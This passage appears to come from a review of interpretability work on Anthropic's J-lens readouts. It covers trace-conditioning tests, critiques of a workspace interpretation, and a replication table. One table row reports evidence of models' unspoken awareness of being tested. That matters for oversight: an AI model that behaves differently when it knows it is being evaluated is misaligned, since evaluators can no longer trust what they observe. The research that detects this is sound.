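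The base model's readouts also contained some words of failure and conflict, which makes the contrast less sharp. Dehaene and Naccache had asked for tests of whether the model represents its confidence, its errors and the limits of its knowledge. Anthropic's result on "damn" is ambiguous and at best a partial answer on errors, and it does not address the other two.

Another of their proposals bears on planning. In trace conditioning, an animal has to link two events separated by a gap, which they think requires holding the first in mind. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic suggested a version for Claude in which the first word of a list determines the last. For example, "violin" at the start always means "river" at the end, with a varying number of unrelated words in between. In preliminary results, removing the J-space made the model worse at completing the list when the gap was long but not when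 the two words were adjacent. If this holds up, it would show that the J-space helps carry information to a distant word. The model could still keep "violin" available and work out "river" only at the end, so the result would not show that "river" is represented in advance.

Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study possible consciousness in AI systems, ask whether the words in the readouts reflect a single system. They accept that some representations are available for report and reasoning, but distinguish this from a system with shared mechanisms that control what enters it and how it is used. The J-lens selects whatever promotes later words, so "rabbit", "unsafe" and "BUT" could have little else in common.

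Anthropic's best evidence for a shared mechanism is a set of attention heads that carry J-lens vectors between positions especially well. Butlin and colleagues find this inconclusive because the heads' scores are averages, so the heads might carry only some of the vectors. A shared mechanism would matter for the Assistant's reactions, because Claude's ability to report an implanted "lightning" would then make it more likely that its reply can also use "sorry" from the user's message. If there are many separate routes instead, each needs its own test. *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (2026) later developed a protocol of interventions to check whether a workspace performs the computation, but applied it mainly to models built and trained for the purpose.

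Butlin and colleagues describe the post-training result more cautiously than Dehaene and Naccache. They say the post-trained model "sometimes" represents the Assistant's possible reactions during the user's turn, and they treat the idea of a workspace without a self as a tentative interpretation. They also object that the J-space is tied to single tokens, so it may split one concept into several words or miss it. The template lens and *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* address the concepts it misses, but no one has used either to compare a base and a post-trained model.

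Two sets of open lenses come close to allowing that comparison. *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training* covers 24 checkpoints, but all of them precede post-training. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) applies one lens, fitted on the base model, to that model and to three stages of its post-training. Using a single lens ensures that differences between stages don't come from changes in the lens, but it may miss words whose directions post-training has changed. The researchers study algorithmic reasoning, and they treat the readouts as descriptions, not as evidence of what the model uses. Someone could use the same checkpoints to track "sorry" and "unsafe" on a user's message from stage to stage.

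### Which claims have held outside Anthropic

| Claim | Status | Outside evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Middle-layer readouts contain hidden words | Replicated | Translation and misspellings in Qwen 3.6 27B; "spider" in a 4B Gemma |
| The J-lens finds such words earlier than the logit lens | Partly replicated | Held in examples from Qwen and Gemma; the GPT-2 tests measured later tokens instead, and the J-lens did worse |
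| Swapping a word changes what the model reports | Partly replicated | Weak effect in Qwen 3.6 27B |
| The model uses the hidden word as a step towards its answer | Partly replicated | Swaps change answers, but answer swaps did better in Qwen 3.6 27B and the Germany control failed in two models |
| The J-lens reveals and controls a planned rhyme | Partly replicated | Readouts in Qwen3-8B; Nanda's attempt failed |
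| The J-lens shows the steps of mental arithmetic | Not replicated | One failed attempt in Qwen 3.6 27B |
| Routine tasks bypass the J-space | Not replicated | Failed in models of up to 9B |
| Readouts reveal unspoken awareness of being tested | Partly replicated | AUC of 0.531 or 0.717, depending on the word list |
| Post-training adds the Assistant's reactions to the user's words | Untested | None |
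| "Disclaimer", "BUT" and "damn" reflect self-monitoring | Untested | None |
| Training reflections changes behaviour through the J-space | Untested | None |
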